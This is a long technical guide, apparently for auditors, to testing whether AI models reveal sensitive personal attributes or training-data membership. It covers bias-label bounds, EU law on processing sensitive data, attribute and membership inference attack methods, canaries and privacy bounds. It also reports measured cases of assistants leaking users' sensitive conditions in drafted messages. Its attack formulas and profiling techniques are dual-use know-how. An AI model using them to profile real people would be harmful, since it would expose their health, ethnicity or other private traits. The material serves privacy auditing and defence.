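| Who the 100 silent people might be | Group's approval rate | Everyone else's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the refused are in the group, all the approved outside it | 200 of 450 (44%) | 350 of 550 (64%) | 19 points |
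| All the approved are in the group, all the refused outside it | 250 of 450 (56%) | 300 of 550 (55%) | −1 point |

With a tenth of the labels missing, the data alone are consistent with a gap nearly twice as large or with no gap. These limits are called bounds, and calculating them requires no assumption about who stayed silent. Neither extreme is likely, and the auditor can narrow the range by assuming, for instance, that between 30% and 60% of the silent people belong to the group. The report should state any such assumption, since the narrower range depends on it.

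The same method works for testing whether a model can infer an illness. If a model flags 100 people as ill, 60 confirm it, 20 deny it and 20 don't answer, between 60% and 80% of the flags are correct.

### Holding sensitive data in order to test with them

Better labels require holding more sensitive data. This conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimization, which says an organization should process only the personal data it needs. A company that never recorded its customers' ethnicity has less to leak, but can't measure whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

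In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act already let developers of "high-risk" systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to organizations that use those systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the member states restored the test of "strict necessity" (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

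Several of the conditions directly affect how an auditor can work:

- **Other data come first.** The company can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job effectively. An auditor should therefore try invented people first, and record why they weren't enough.
- **Other parties get no access.** Read literally, this prevents a company from handing its labeled data to an outside auditor. The auditor may have to write the tests and let the company run them, which means trusting the company to run them properly, or else collect separate data on another legal basis, such as the participants' explicit consent.
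- **The data have an end date.** The company has to delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it later retrains the model, the auditor may be unable to repeat the test on the same people.

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. Comparing a hiring model's scores across ethnic groups clearly fits that purpose. Testing whether a chatbot can infer that a user is ill fits it less well when no decision depends on the inference.

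For most systems, the article gives permission but imposes no obligation. It explicitly creates no duty to test for bias outside the rules for developers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk obligations now begin in December 2027 for one class of systems and August 2028 for the other. Until then, a company that does not want to know whether its system is biased can in many cases lawfully decline to collect the labels, unless another law, such as a hiring-audit law, requires the test.

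### What each level of access makes testable

The auditor should decide which questions need to be answered and then ask for the access required to answer them. If the developer offers less access, the auditor has to drop some of the questions.

| The auditor gets | What this makes testable | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model states an inference, and whether its decisions change when a proxy changes | Whether the model encodes an attribute that never affects the outputs tested |
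| Scores, such as the probability of each answer | Shifts too small to change the final answer, and how confident the model is in its guesses | Where in the model the estimate comes from |
| Weights and internal states | Whether a probe can read the attribute, and whether changing it inside the model changes the output | Whose records the developer used, and which of them led to the inference |
| Training data | Whether any record states the fact, whether suspected proxies are present, and whether a particular person's record is there | What the model learned from the data |
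| Power to retrain | Whether the inference disappears when certain records or columns do, and how much the result varies between training runs | Effects of data that the auditor didn't think to remove |

These levels of access have no strict order, and an auditor who combines two of them can answer questions that neither would answer alone. For example, to show that a model inferred a fact about a person rather than memorizing it, the auditor needs both the model's output and a way to check that no training record contained the fact.

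Outputs are the easiest for the developer to provide. Scores are a small additional request and can make a large difference, as they did in the coin experiment by Treutlein and colleagues. Sharing weights is riskier for the developer, because anyone who copies them has the model. As a compromise, the auditor can run tests on the developer's computers. Retraining gives the most direct evidence of where an inference came from, but for a large model it may cost far more than the rest of the audit.

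At any level of access, the auditor should get a fixed version of the model. If the developer updates the model during the audit, a difference in results between two groups may be due only to the update.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Auditors have many reasonable options, and if they choose after seeing the results, they can pick whichever gives the answer they prefer. In the résumé study, an auditor could reasonably compare DeepSeek's salary estimates across all six ethnic groups or only across the four that the models reliably recognized, but the share of significant differences is higher with all six. Readers can trust the choice more if the auditor made it before knowing which comparison favored the developer.

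The usual remedy is to register the plan before testing begins by depositing a dated copy that nobody can alter. The plan should state the attributes, the model version, the source of the labels and their estimated error, how missing answers will be handled, and every comparison the auditor intends to make. It should also set a baseline and a threshold for each test.

The choice of baseline can make a model that fails to infer an attribute appear to succeed. If 5% of people have an illness, answering "healthy" every time is right 95% of the time, so a model with 94% accuracy does worse than that constant answer even though it does far better than a coin toss. When the model is given other facts about a person, the fair comparison is usually the imputation baseline, which is how well population statistics predict the attribute from those facts without the model.

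Thresholds are just as easy to adjust afterward. Suppose a model fails if the approval gap exceeds 8 points. With the labels from the first lending example, a true gap of 10 is measured as 7, so the model passes if the threshold applies to the measured gap rather than the corrected one. If the plan doesn't specify which gap to use, the auditor can later choose whichever gives the more convenient result. The plan should also specify what the auditor will report when the bounds include both passing and failing values. "Inconclusive" is a sensible answer, but a developer paying for the audit may press for a more favorable one.

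Publishing the whole plan before the tests would let the developer prepare for them. The auditor can instead leave the plan with a third party until the tests are over, or publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

An auditor who has registered a plan can still follow up unexpected patterns. If the auditor sets aside half of the test data at the start, they can look for patterns in the first half and test them on the second. If a pattern holds there, the report can include it as a confirmed finding, with a note that it wasn't in the original plan.

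## Testing what a model reveals about a person

Once the plan is registered, the auditor can run the basic test, attribute inference, which uses a model to help estimate an unknown attribute of one person. The auditor chooses people whose attribute is on record, hides that attribute, and tries to recover it from the model and the other facts about them.

A high score alone proves very little. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, a paper written with David Wagner, gives the example of an attack that predicts construction workers' sex with 98% accuracy by always answering "male". The test therefore has four steps:

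1. Hide the attribute for a set of people, some from the training data and some from outside it.
2. Query the model about each person and turn its output into a guess, with a score for how confident the guess is.
3. Compare the guesses with the true answers.
4. Guess again without the model, using the same facts about each person and the same background data, and subtract this score from the one in step 3.

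The remainder is what the model adds. Most disagreements about such tests concern step 4.

### Trying each possible value

The classical method works on models that take the sensitive attribute as an input. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which operation a patient had from age, diagnosis, ethnicity and a few other facts. The auditor knows everything about one patient, including the operation, except her ethnicity. The auditor enters her as Hispanic and notes the probability that the model gives to the operation she really had, then enters her as non-Hispanic and does the same. The guess is the value that produced the higher probability:

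guess = the value *t* that maximizes *V*(*y* | *v*, *t*)

Here *v* stands for the known facts, *y* for the true outcome and *V* for the model's confidence in that outcome. If the model was trained on her record, that record included her true ethnicity, so the model should tend to be more confident in her actual operation when given her true ethnicity than when given a false one.

This formula ignores how common each value is. Suppose the model gives her operation a probability of 40% if she is Hispanic and 30% if she isn't. The formula guesses "Hispanic". But if only 20% of patients with her other characteristics are Hispanic, that is probably wrong. A better version multiplies the model's confidence by the population figure:

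guess = the value *t* that maximizes Pr(*t* | *v*) × *V*(*y* | *v*, *t*)

This gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "Hispanic" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "non-Hispanic", so the guess changes to "non-Hispanic". The probability that she is Hispanic is 0.08 divided by the total of 0.32, or 25%. It was 20% without the model, so the model contributed five percentage points. The term Pr(*t* | *v*) is the imputation baseline, and anyone could guess without the model by choosing the value that maximizes this term alone.

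A variant by Mehnaz and colleagues first checks which values lead the model to predict the correct outcome. If exactly one does, that value is the guess. If several do, the method picks the one for which the model is most confident. If none does, it picks the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

When a model doesn't take the attribute as an input, the auditor can't fill in values for it. They can instead train a small classifier to predict the attribute from the model's outputs, using people whose attribute is known, and then test the classifier on other people.

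### Ethnicity in Texas hospital records

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared these methods with guessing the hidden attribute without the model. They trained one small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and another on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000. For the imputation baseline, they trained a separate network to predict the hidden attribute from the rest of the record. The table shows the share of correct guesses.

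| Method | Ethnicity (hospital) | Gender (hospital) | Race (census) | Gender (census) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Imputation, without the model | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Model's confidence alone | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' method | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Confidence multiplied by imputation | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

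For ethnicity, the best method that used the model beat giving everyone the same answer by two points. For race, the methods that ignored how common each value is were right 6% of the time, although giving everyone the same answer would have been right 78% of the time. The largest gain over imputation was five points, for gender in the census data.

An average can hide the few people who are most exposed, so Jayaraman and Evans also ranked 10,000 patients from the training data by how likely each was to be Hispanic. They then measured precision, the share of the top 100 who were Hispanic. Picking patients at random would give a precision of 0.28.

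For this test they added a white-box method. It takes some patients whose ethnicity is known and enters them all into the model as Hispanic, including those who aren't. It then finds the ten neurons (individual numbers in the internal states) that are most active for the patients who really are Hispanic, and uses a weighted average of those ten to score everyone else.

The researchers varied how many similar patient records the person doing the guessing already had. Both methods in this table that use the model also use imputation.

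| Records already known | Without the model | With the model's outputs | With its internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The outputs alone, without imputation, scored 0.28, the same as picking at random.

### What the other party already knows

Someone with 5,000 similar records gains almost nothing from the model, because those records already show how ethnicity relates to everything else. Fifty records, about 14 of them from Hispanic patients, are too few to work out that relationship, but they seem to be enough to find the neurons that carry it in the model, which learned it from 50,000 records. An insurer with a large patient database would probably learn little from this model, while an outsider with a copy of the weights could learn a lot. The model is also more useful to someone whose records come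 from a different population. With 5,000 records from small hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, imputation scored 0.44 and the neurons alone scored 0.49.

Using 0.24 as the baseline slightly overstates the model's contribution. Random picking would achieve 0.28, so the neural network trained on 50 records guessed poorly, and a simpler method might have done better. In the census data, imputation scored 0.91 with 5,000 records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.55 with 50, even though 50 records should not be more useful than 500. The auditor should try several ways of guessing without the model and subtract the best score. White-box access still improved on random picking, raising precision from 0.28 to 0.50.

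Most of this risk comes from patterns the model learns about the population, so it remains even if a person's record is left out of the training data. With 5,000 known records, imputation rated an average of 76 patients as unlikely to be Hispanic while the neurons rated them as very likely. About 39 of them were Hispanic. When Jayaraman and Evans deleted those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, an average of 23 were still exposed, along with 11 others who hadn't been exposed before. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, also made no clear difference to precision.

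Some researchers regard inferences from population patterns as ordinary science, not a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the pattern is already public, since anyone could then make the same guess, but they think releasing the model creates a real risk when it isn't. They also point out that a person harmed by a correct guess has no reason to care which kind of inference produced it.

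### Comparing with people outside the training data

Another common baseline is to run the same attack on non-members, people whose records the developer didn't use. Francis describes how much this can change a result. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues reported that a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin exposed private attributes of patients, with precision 22% better than a baseline that used only how common each value was. But they had also run the attack on patients held back from training, and compared with the results for those patients, the improvement was only 3%.

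Francis concludes that the original study misjudged the risk. That is right for the patients in the training data, who lost little by being included. But the attack on the held-back patients also used the model, so the 3% doesn't measure how much the model improves on guessing without it. To measure that, an auditor needs to compare the attack with imputation. An audit of sensitive inferences should report both comparisons.

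### The dispute over the 2010 US census

A much larger argument, over the 2010 US census, has also centered on baselines. In 2019, John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported an attack that reconstructed individual records from the tables the bureau had published after the census. It correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population and could identify 17% by linking the records to public data. Two years later, Ruggles and Van Riper showed that assigning attributes at random from national statistics gave reconstructions of similar quality.

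Also in 2021, in response to Alabama's lawsuit against the bureau, Abowd presented results on inferring race and ethnicity from a person's age, sex and census block (a small geographic area). Francis replied in 2022 that the simple rule of assuming everyone in a block belongs to its largest group did even better.

The bureau's revised analysis in 2023 stopped counting members of the largest group as vulnerable and looked at everyone else. The attack could predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or more than 900,000 people. But the bureau compared the attack only with random guesses drawn from the smaller groups in each block, because it considered that a full comparison with non-members would take too many resources. A stronger baseline might have reduced the figure.

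This account comes from Francis, who took part in the dispute. Still, both sides usefully changed the question. The early figures covered the whole population, and a simple baseline matched or beat them. The later figure covers a small group about whom the attack is nearly always right, which an average would have hidden. Francis therefore recommends measuring both precision and recall, the share of people for whom an attack makes a prediction. In experiments on moderately anonymized data, measuring both identified a risk in over 25% of the attacks that the earlier approach had labeled safe.

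### How much should the baseline know?

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that the imputation baseline is unrealistic. It gives the guesser a dataset with the same make-up as the private training data, down to the correlations within each small group, and an outsider would almost never have one. (Mehnaz had designed one of the methods that Jayaraman and Evans found no better than imputation.)

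They tested the objection on a standard census dataset in which 52% of people had the hidden attribute. When only 10% or 20% of the people in the outsider's data had it, imputation did worse than two methods that used the model's outputs and were right about 70% of the time. Giving the outsider more records of the same kind didn't help. But the outsider's data was very badly skewed, and an outsider who knew the true overall share could probably correct for much of the error.

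Their better argument concerns small groups. When the auditor switches the attribute in a record, the model's confidence changes most in groups where the attribute is closely tied to the outcome. Kabir and colleagues measure that change for each group and attack only the groups where it is largest, which requires no outside data with known attributes. On the same census dataset, this gave the following accuracy:

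| Who the attack targets | With the model's outputs | Ideal imputation | Imputation from mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70–71% | 74% | 65% |
| A tenth, chosen by occupation | 82% | 82% | 65% |
| A tenth, chosen by occupation, work, race and sex | 87% | 78% | 69% |

Each method chose its own tenth, so the lower rows don't compare the same people. Even so, they are evidence that black-box access can matter for some groups when it appears not to matter on average.

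Francis, by contrast, argues that the baseline should be an ideal that would leave privacy intact even if the guesser had all the original data except the target's own record. His reason is that nobody can know what a real attacker knows. The two baselines suit different purposes. If the model beats the ideal baseline, it reveals something that the population pattern doesn't. If it beats only a realistic outsider's guess, it has given that outsider the pattern, which may still be a serious leak when the pattern comes from private hospital records. Auditors can report both comparisons, as long as they also give the number and source of the records each guesser had.

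### Language models that profile people

A language model can infer an attribute without a data column for it, so an auditor can give the model a person's messages and ask for the person's age or religion. This kind of test goes back to *Beyond Memorization*, the 2023 Reddit study by Staab and colleagues. The clues can be indirect. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection, which suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne.

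Researchers have since extended the test to photos, voices and the advertisements a person sees. The baseline is harder to set because there are no population statistics on, for example, the religion of people who write in a certain way. Researchers use substitutes, some of which are too easy to beat.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash profile 891 Australian Facebook users from over 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them, without seeing anything the users wrote. The model identified their gender correctly 75% of the time. Always guessing the most common gender in the national census was right only 36% of the time, because the volunteers' gender balance differed from the country's. With two genders to choose from, always guessing the other one would have been right 64% of the time. The model's gain over that baseline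 is about 11 points, compared with 38 over the census baseline.

The results for political party have the same weakness. The model was right 40% of the time, compared with 3% for always guessing the party that the national figures favored. The other 97% of users were split among four answers, so at least one of those answers must have been correct for at least 24% of users, and possibly for many more. The model clearly beat the census guess on age, choosing the right bracket 41% of the time compared with 21%. On income, both were right about 9% of the time.

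A model's guesses can also be compared with people's. Six people looked at the advertisements from 100 browsing sessions and guessed gender correctly 74% of the time on average, while GPT-5 scored 76%. On education, the people scored 34% and the best model 51%. The people saw the images, while the models read text descriptions of them. This comparison shows whether a model can replace a person, perhaps at far lower cost, but not whether the inference is easy.

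### A control group for an assistant's replies

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) solve the baseline problem with a control group. They test assistants that write messages for a user and have access to stored memories about that user. If the user has diabetes, the assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but the recipient can guess it.

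The researchers invented ten users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a dinner. A second language model reads only the reply and guesses what is private about the sender. They then remove the sensitive memories, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the test:

leakage = share of cases with a correct guess − share with the same guess when the memories are absent

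The subtraction removes guesses the recipient would have made anyway, by chance or from the user's other details. The results below are for assistants instructed not to overshare, and count only the recipient's first guess.

| Assistant | Reply names the attribute | Recipient guesses it, minus control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
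| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

An auditor who searched the replies for "diabetes" and its synonyms would have found almost nothing in the first three. All five models leaked more without the instruction, from 16.6% for Gemini to 59.7% for Muse Spark.

Each assistant wrote five replies per case, and a case counted as a leak if at least one reply revealed the attribute. These percentages are therefore not the chance that a single reply reveals it. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of revealing the attribute, 23% of cases would count as leaks. Counting cases this way is reasonable for measuring the risk to someone who sends many messages, but the auditor should also report the rate per reply.

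The test also measures what an assistant discloses rather than what it can infer, because most of the sensitive memories named the condition. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the conditions' names and leaving only details, such as a list of insulin supplies. GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage was almost unchanged, at 20.6%.

### What refusals do to a score

Many models decline to answer questions about sensitive attributes, so a scoring rule has to cover refusals. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, tested 13 models on over 22,000 voice recordings and counted every refusal as a miss. The nine models they list as open-source identified the speaker's gender 93% of the time on average. GPT-4o-Audio, by then an old model, was right 4% of the time and refused 63% of the time.

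Even with refusals excluded, GPT-4o-Audio correctly told men's voices from women's in only 12% of its answers, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of those answers probably avoided the question in ways that the scoring didn't count as refusals. A score well below chance is usually a sign that the test measured something other than the ability to infer, so this result doesn't show that the model can't tell the voices apart.

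The same problem affects one of the study's own checks. To show that the models used the sound of the voice and not the words, Wang and colleagues gave them written transcripts instead. Accuracy fell well below random guessing, but it should have fallen only to about chance if the transcripts merely contained no clues. In a more convincing check, they compared each model's guesses about real voices with its guesses about empty audio. Some weaker models gave nearly the same spread of answers about income for both, so those answers reflected a default and not the speaker's voice.

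Refusal rates can also change while a model's ability to infer stays the same. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction not to infer personal attributes, the average refusal rate across six models rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. An auditor who tests only the version with the instruction will learn how the product behaves, but someone with a copy of the model can leave the instruction out. For this reason, *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, an early study of photos, published in 2024, used prompts that would avoid understating what the models could do.

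Some refusals still include a guess. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) lists replies from models that were shown two photos and asked about sexual orientation. One model replied that it was impossible to tell from a photo, but added that one of the images had features often associated with the LGBTQ community. A program that searches for refusals would probably classify this answer as safe.

At the other extreme, *PrivMark* (2026) counts any attribute that a model states about a person in a photo, without checking whether it is true. This measure suits a company that wants its product to stop making such statements, since wrong ones can hurt people too, but it can't show that the model can infer anything. A report is clearest when it gives separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers, vague answers and refusals.

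### Public facts and invented people

If the correct answer is on the internet, a model may reproduce it from its training data instead of inferring it. Wang and colleagues took some of their labels from the official biographies of people who had given public lectures. A model that was trained on those biographies and recognized the lecture could recall the speaker's education, and the test would wrongly count this as inferring education from voice. Their results do not prove that this happened, but an auditor can reduce the risk by choosing people with little public presence or by separately asking the model who the speaker is.

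Models that can search the web make this harder. *Profiling for Pennies* describes an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation and builds a profile in under ten minutes, for less than $3, with over 90% of its facts correct. The paper sorts personal information into facts that a search finds directly, facts implied by the context of one source, and facts that emerge only from combining sources. An email address on a university page belongs in the first group, and copying it requires no inference, so an auditor who wants to measure inference has to score the groups separately.

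It also helps to ask the model which evidence led to its guess. *GraphProfiler* (2026) shows reviewers the passages that a system cited and asks whether they support its conclusion. If they don't, the guess may have come from memory, or from a stereotype that happened to be right. This check is fairly noisy, though. Two human reviewers agreed on only 72% of cases.

Testing on invented people avoids the problem of public facts. But when a language model writes the profiles, it may fill them with the same stereotypes that another language model later uses to guess, which inflates the score. The score also depends on whether the models see text alone or images too. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used synthetic profiles and reported an average score for sex of 19% from text alone and 93% when the models also saw images. The 93% mostly shows that models can recognize a man or a woman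 in a picture, and the 19% is again too far below a coin toss to measure what the text reveals.

Tests that use invented profiles also often have few of them. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 36 attributes, but with only 40 synthetic profiles. Testing more models would improve the comparison between models without making the results more representative of people. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) used 508 everyday videos from 58 real participants in China. This makes the clues more realistic, but if a model recognizes something distinctive about one participant, it can be right about all of that person's videos. Auditors should therefore base their estimates of uncertainty on the number of people, not the number of videos or messages.

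## Testing what a model reveals about its training data

A model that correctly guesses that a patient is Hispanic may be applying a pattern it learned from thousands of records, or it may have memorized her record. Auditors have two kinds of test for what a model reveals about its training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. Property inference, also called distribution inference, estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease.

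Membership inference helps detect memorization, but it reveals very little about the correlations behind most sensitive inferences. Property inference comes closer to measuring those correlations, because they are patterns across many records.

### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's errors on its training records, so the model usually fits those records better than similar ones that were not in the training data. To use this difference, an auditor collects records known to be in the training data (members) and records known not to be (non-members). The auditor then computes a score for each record from the model's output and flags every record that scores above a chosen threshold as a member.

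A common score for language models is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts each successive piece of a text. Low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on the text. To compute perplexity, the auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to these pieces, not just the text it generates.

Evidence that a model was trained on a long document may come from only a few passages. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, therefore split each document into chunks and combine the results without diluting a strong signal from one chunk. Their method can also flag suspicious documents in a collection while limiting the expected share of false accusations.

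Auditors usually report the share of members that the test flags (the true-positive rate) and the share of non-members that it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate). A test that flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members misses most members, but the records it flags are usually members.

### From hit rates to a privacy bound

These two rates can also disprove a developer's privacy claim. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. More precisely, take a training procedure *A*, a dataset *D*, and a second dataset *D′* that differs from it by one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

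Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D′*) is in *E*] + δ

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one person's record can make any result at most about 10% more likely. The δ term allows a small exception to this limit and is normally close to zero.

"The test flags this record as a member" is one possible result, so the formula applies to it. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. Rearranging the formula gives a lower bound on ε:

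ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

With a true-positive rate of 20%, a false-positive rate of 1% and δ near zero, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 must be wrong, because an ε of 1 would allow a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% at the same false-positive rate.

The measured rates are estimates, so a careful auditor calculates the bound from the ends of their confidence intervals that make it lowest. If the 20% and 1% came from 1,000 independent trials each, the 95% intervals would allow the first rate to be as low as 17.6% and the second as high as 1.8%, and the bound would fall to about 2.3.

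The audit can prove that ε is at least a certain size, but not that ε is small, because a low bound may mean that the model protects its records well or that the auditor used a weak test.

### Canaries

The formula compares training with a record to training without it, so early audits trained many models with the record and many without it. This takes far too much computation for a large language model. A method that Steinke and colleagues published in 2023 needs only one training run. The auditor inserts many records, called canaries, into the training data and measures their trace afterward.

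The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each. The developer includes only the canaries that came up heads in the training data. The auditor then guesses which ones the model saw, and may skip uncertain cases. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ at zero, each guess has at most an exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) chance of being right, which is 73% for an ε of 1 and 95% for an ε of 3. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, they can reject an ε of 1, because a score that high would then occur less than once in 10,000 audits.

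Canaries have to go in before training because coin flips decide which ones are inserted and which are withheld. This ensures that the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in whether the model trained on them. The auditor can write more canaries after training, but the model won't have trained on any of them.

Canaries also require an honest developer. If the developer knows all 1,000 candidates and trains on every one, including those meant to be withheld, the two groups will look alike, and the audit will find little leakage even if the model has memorized them all.

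### Why tests added after training mislead

Without canaries, an auditor has to find members and non-members among existing records. Auditors often treat documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. But the two groups also differ in topics, vocabulary and style because they were written at different times.

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, illustrate the problem with a model that ignores its training data and so can't leak anything. Suppose the members (the texts in the training data) are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. A classifier can tell the two groups apart from their wording alone. An auditor who credits this success to the model has been misled by confounding and will report a leak that doesn't exist.

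The effect can be very large. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained further on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. When the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, the test scored an AUC above 0.95, close to perfect. When they were other Biden titles, it scored about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

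Researchers still use date-based labels. One of the four datasets that Niu and colleagues test on consists of books. They treat books published in or before 2021 as presumed members and those from 2023 as non-members. Their error guarantees require known non-members that resemble the documents under test in everything except membership, and that resemblance is doubtful when the labels are based on publication dates.

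A poor choice of non-members can also hide a leak. Cebere and colleagues give the example of a wildlife dataset with long runs of nearly identical photos. If one frame is in the training data and the next is among the non-members, the model will fit both well, and the test will find no difference between them.

### Random strings already in the data

In 2026, researchers published several ways to fix tests run after training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings that are already in the data and work like canaries. Web pages and computer code contain many random strings with a fixed format, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (codes computed from a file to identify it). Since anyone can generate more strings in the same format, an auditor can produce non-members that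 differ from the strings in the data only by chance.

Rossi and colleagues tested Pythia-12b, an open model whose training data is public. For each real string, they generated 127 others and checked whether the model responded differently to the real one. On code strings from the training data, the best single score reached an AUC of 0.72. On code outside the training data, the same score was at chance, as it should be.

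They also combined several scores to test whether a model had trained on a whole collection. Using 100 real strings from each collection, they correctly identified every training collection they tried, across four models, and raised no false alarms on data held back from training. The combined test worked even for a collection of question-and-answer pages on which each score alone had been close to chance.

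The generated strings must follow exactly the same pattern as the real ones. If the real ones use lowercase letters and the generated ones use capitals, the model may react to that difference, and the auditor will get false positives. The data must also contain enough such strings. A hospital's patient records may not have any, although Rossi and colleagues created a substitute for math problems by changing the numbers in them.

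### Correcting for differences between the groups

When no random strings are available, an auditor can try to measure how much members and non-members differ and correct for the difference. Even and colleagues train a separate classifier to estimate, from a record's content alone, how likely the record is to be a member. They then give more weight to the non-members that look most like members. A non-member rated 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4 (0.8/0.2), and one rated 20% likely gets a weight of 0.25.

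Cebere and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use a similar classifier to calculate a privacy bound. They call this zero-run auditing because it requires no new training. If the content alone makes a record 99% likely to be a member, a correct guess of "member" is very weak evidence of a leak, so they keep only about one in 100 such guesses, chosen at random. If the content gives no hint either way, they keep every correct guess. They then compare the number of remaining correct guesses with the number the claimed level of privacy would allow.

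In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use the non-members they have to learn how a record's content relates to its score, then predict what scores well-matched non-members would have received. They also estimate how far this prediction could inflate the result and subtract that amount.

The table compares some of the results. The last two rows give a lower bound on μ, an alternative to ε. A given μ means that detecting one person's record is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, whose centers are μ standard deviations apart, a number came from.

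| Data | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | With well-matched non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-statement titles (Even) | AUC | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Photos, some with added noise (Even) | AUC | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia text and artificial text (Cebere) | μ | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 | not reported |
| Photos and brightened photos (Yang) | μ | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

All three methods remove most of the false signal, but the last row shows that a correction can also remove some of the real signal. Yang and colleagues tested scientific papers, where members and non-members were three years apart, and their corrected bounds of 1.37 and 1.39 were closer to the 1.49 for well-matched non-members.

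The corrections by Even, Cebere and their colleagues assume that the two groups overlap, so that some non-members resemble each kind of member. Cebere and colleagues tested a case where they don't, using a setup from earlier research with emails from the energy company Enron as members and emails from a spam-filter benchmark as non-members. Classifiers could separate the two from content alone with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. This comparison can't reveal whether the model leaks the Enron emails, so the zero bound doesn't show that the model protects them.

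They also assume that the classifier detects every relevant difference between the groups. If it misses one, the auditor will attribute that difference to the model and overstate the leakage. Nobody can prove that a classifier has missed nothing, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that skeptics can try to build a better one. Yang and colleagues assume instead that the relation between content and score is the same in both groups, and that their practice predictions are off by at least as much as the real one. They acknowledge that their guarantee rests on strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

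Auditors should therefore arrange for canaries before training when they can. For models that already exist, random strings are probably the next best option, because the auditor controls how the non-members are made.

### Why a perfect result leaves correlations in place

A model can infer sensitive facts about people even if it passes all of these tests and nobody can tell whether a particular record was in its training data.

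In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patients. Of the 20,000 with a certain habit, 6,000 (30%) have a disease, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the hospital deletes one patient who has both the habit and the disease, 5,999 of the remaining 19,999 have the disease, or 29.996%. The model learns practically the same rule with or without her record, so membership inference doesn't detect whether it was used. But the model still rates anyone with the habit, including her, as three times as likely to have the disease.

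Differential privacy is designed to limit the effect of a single record, and the limit is looser for larger groups of records. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.01 means that one record can change the probability of any result by up to about 1%. A thousand records together can change it by a factor of up to exp(10), or about 22,000. Differential privacy therefore allows a pattern shared by a thousand patients to shape the model, even though each patient's own record has almost no effect.

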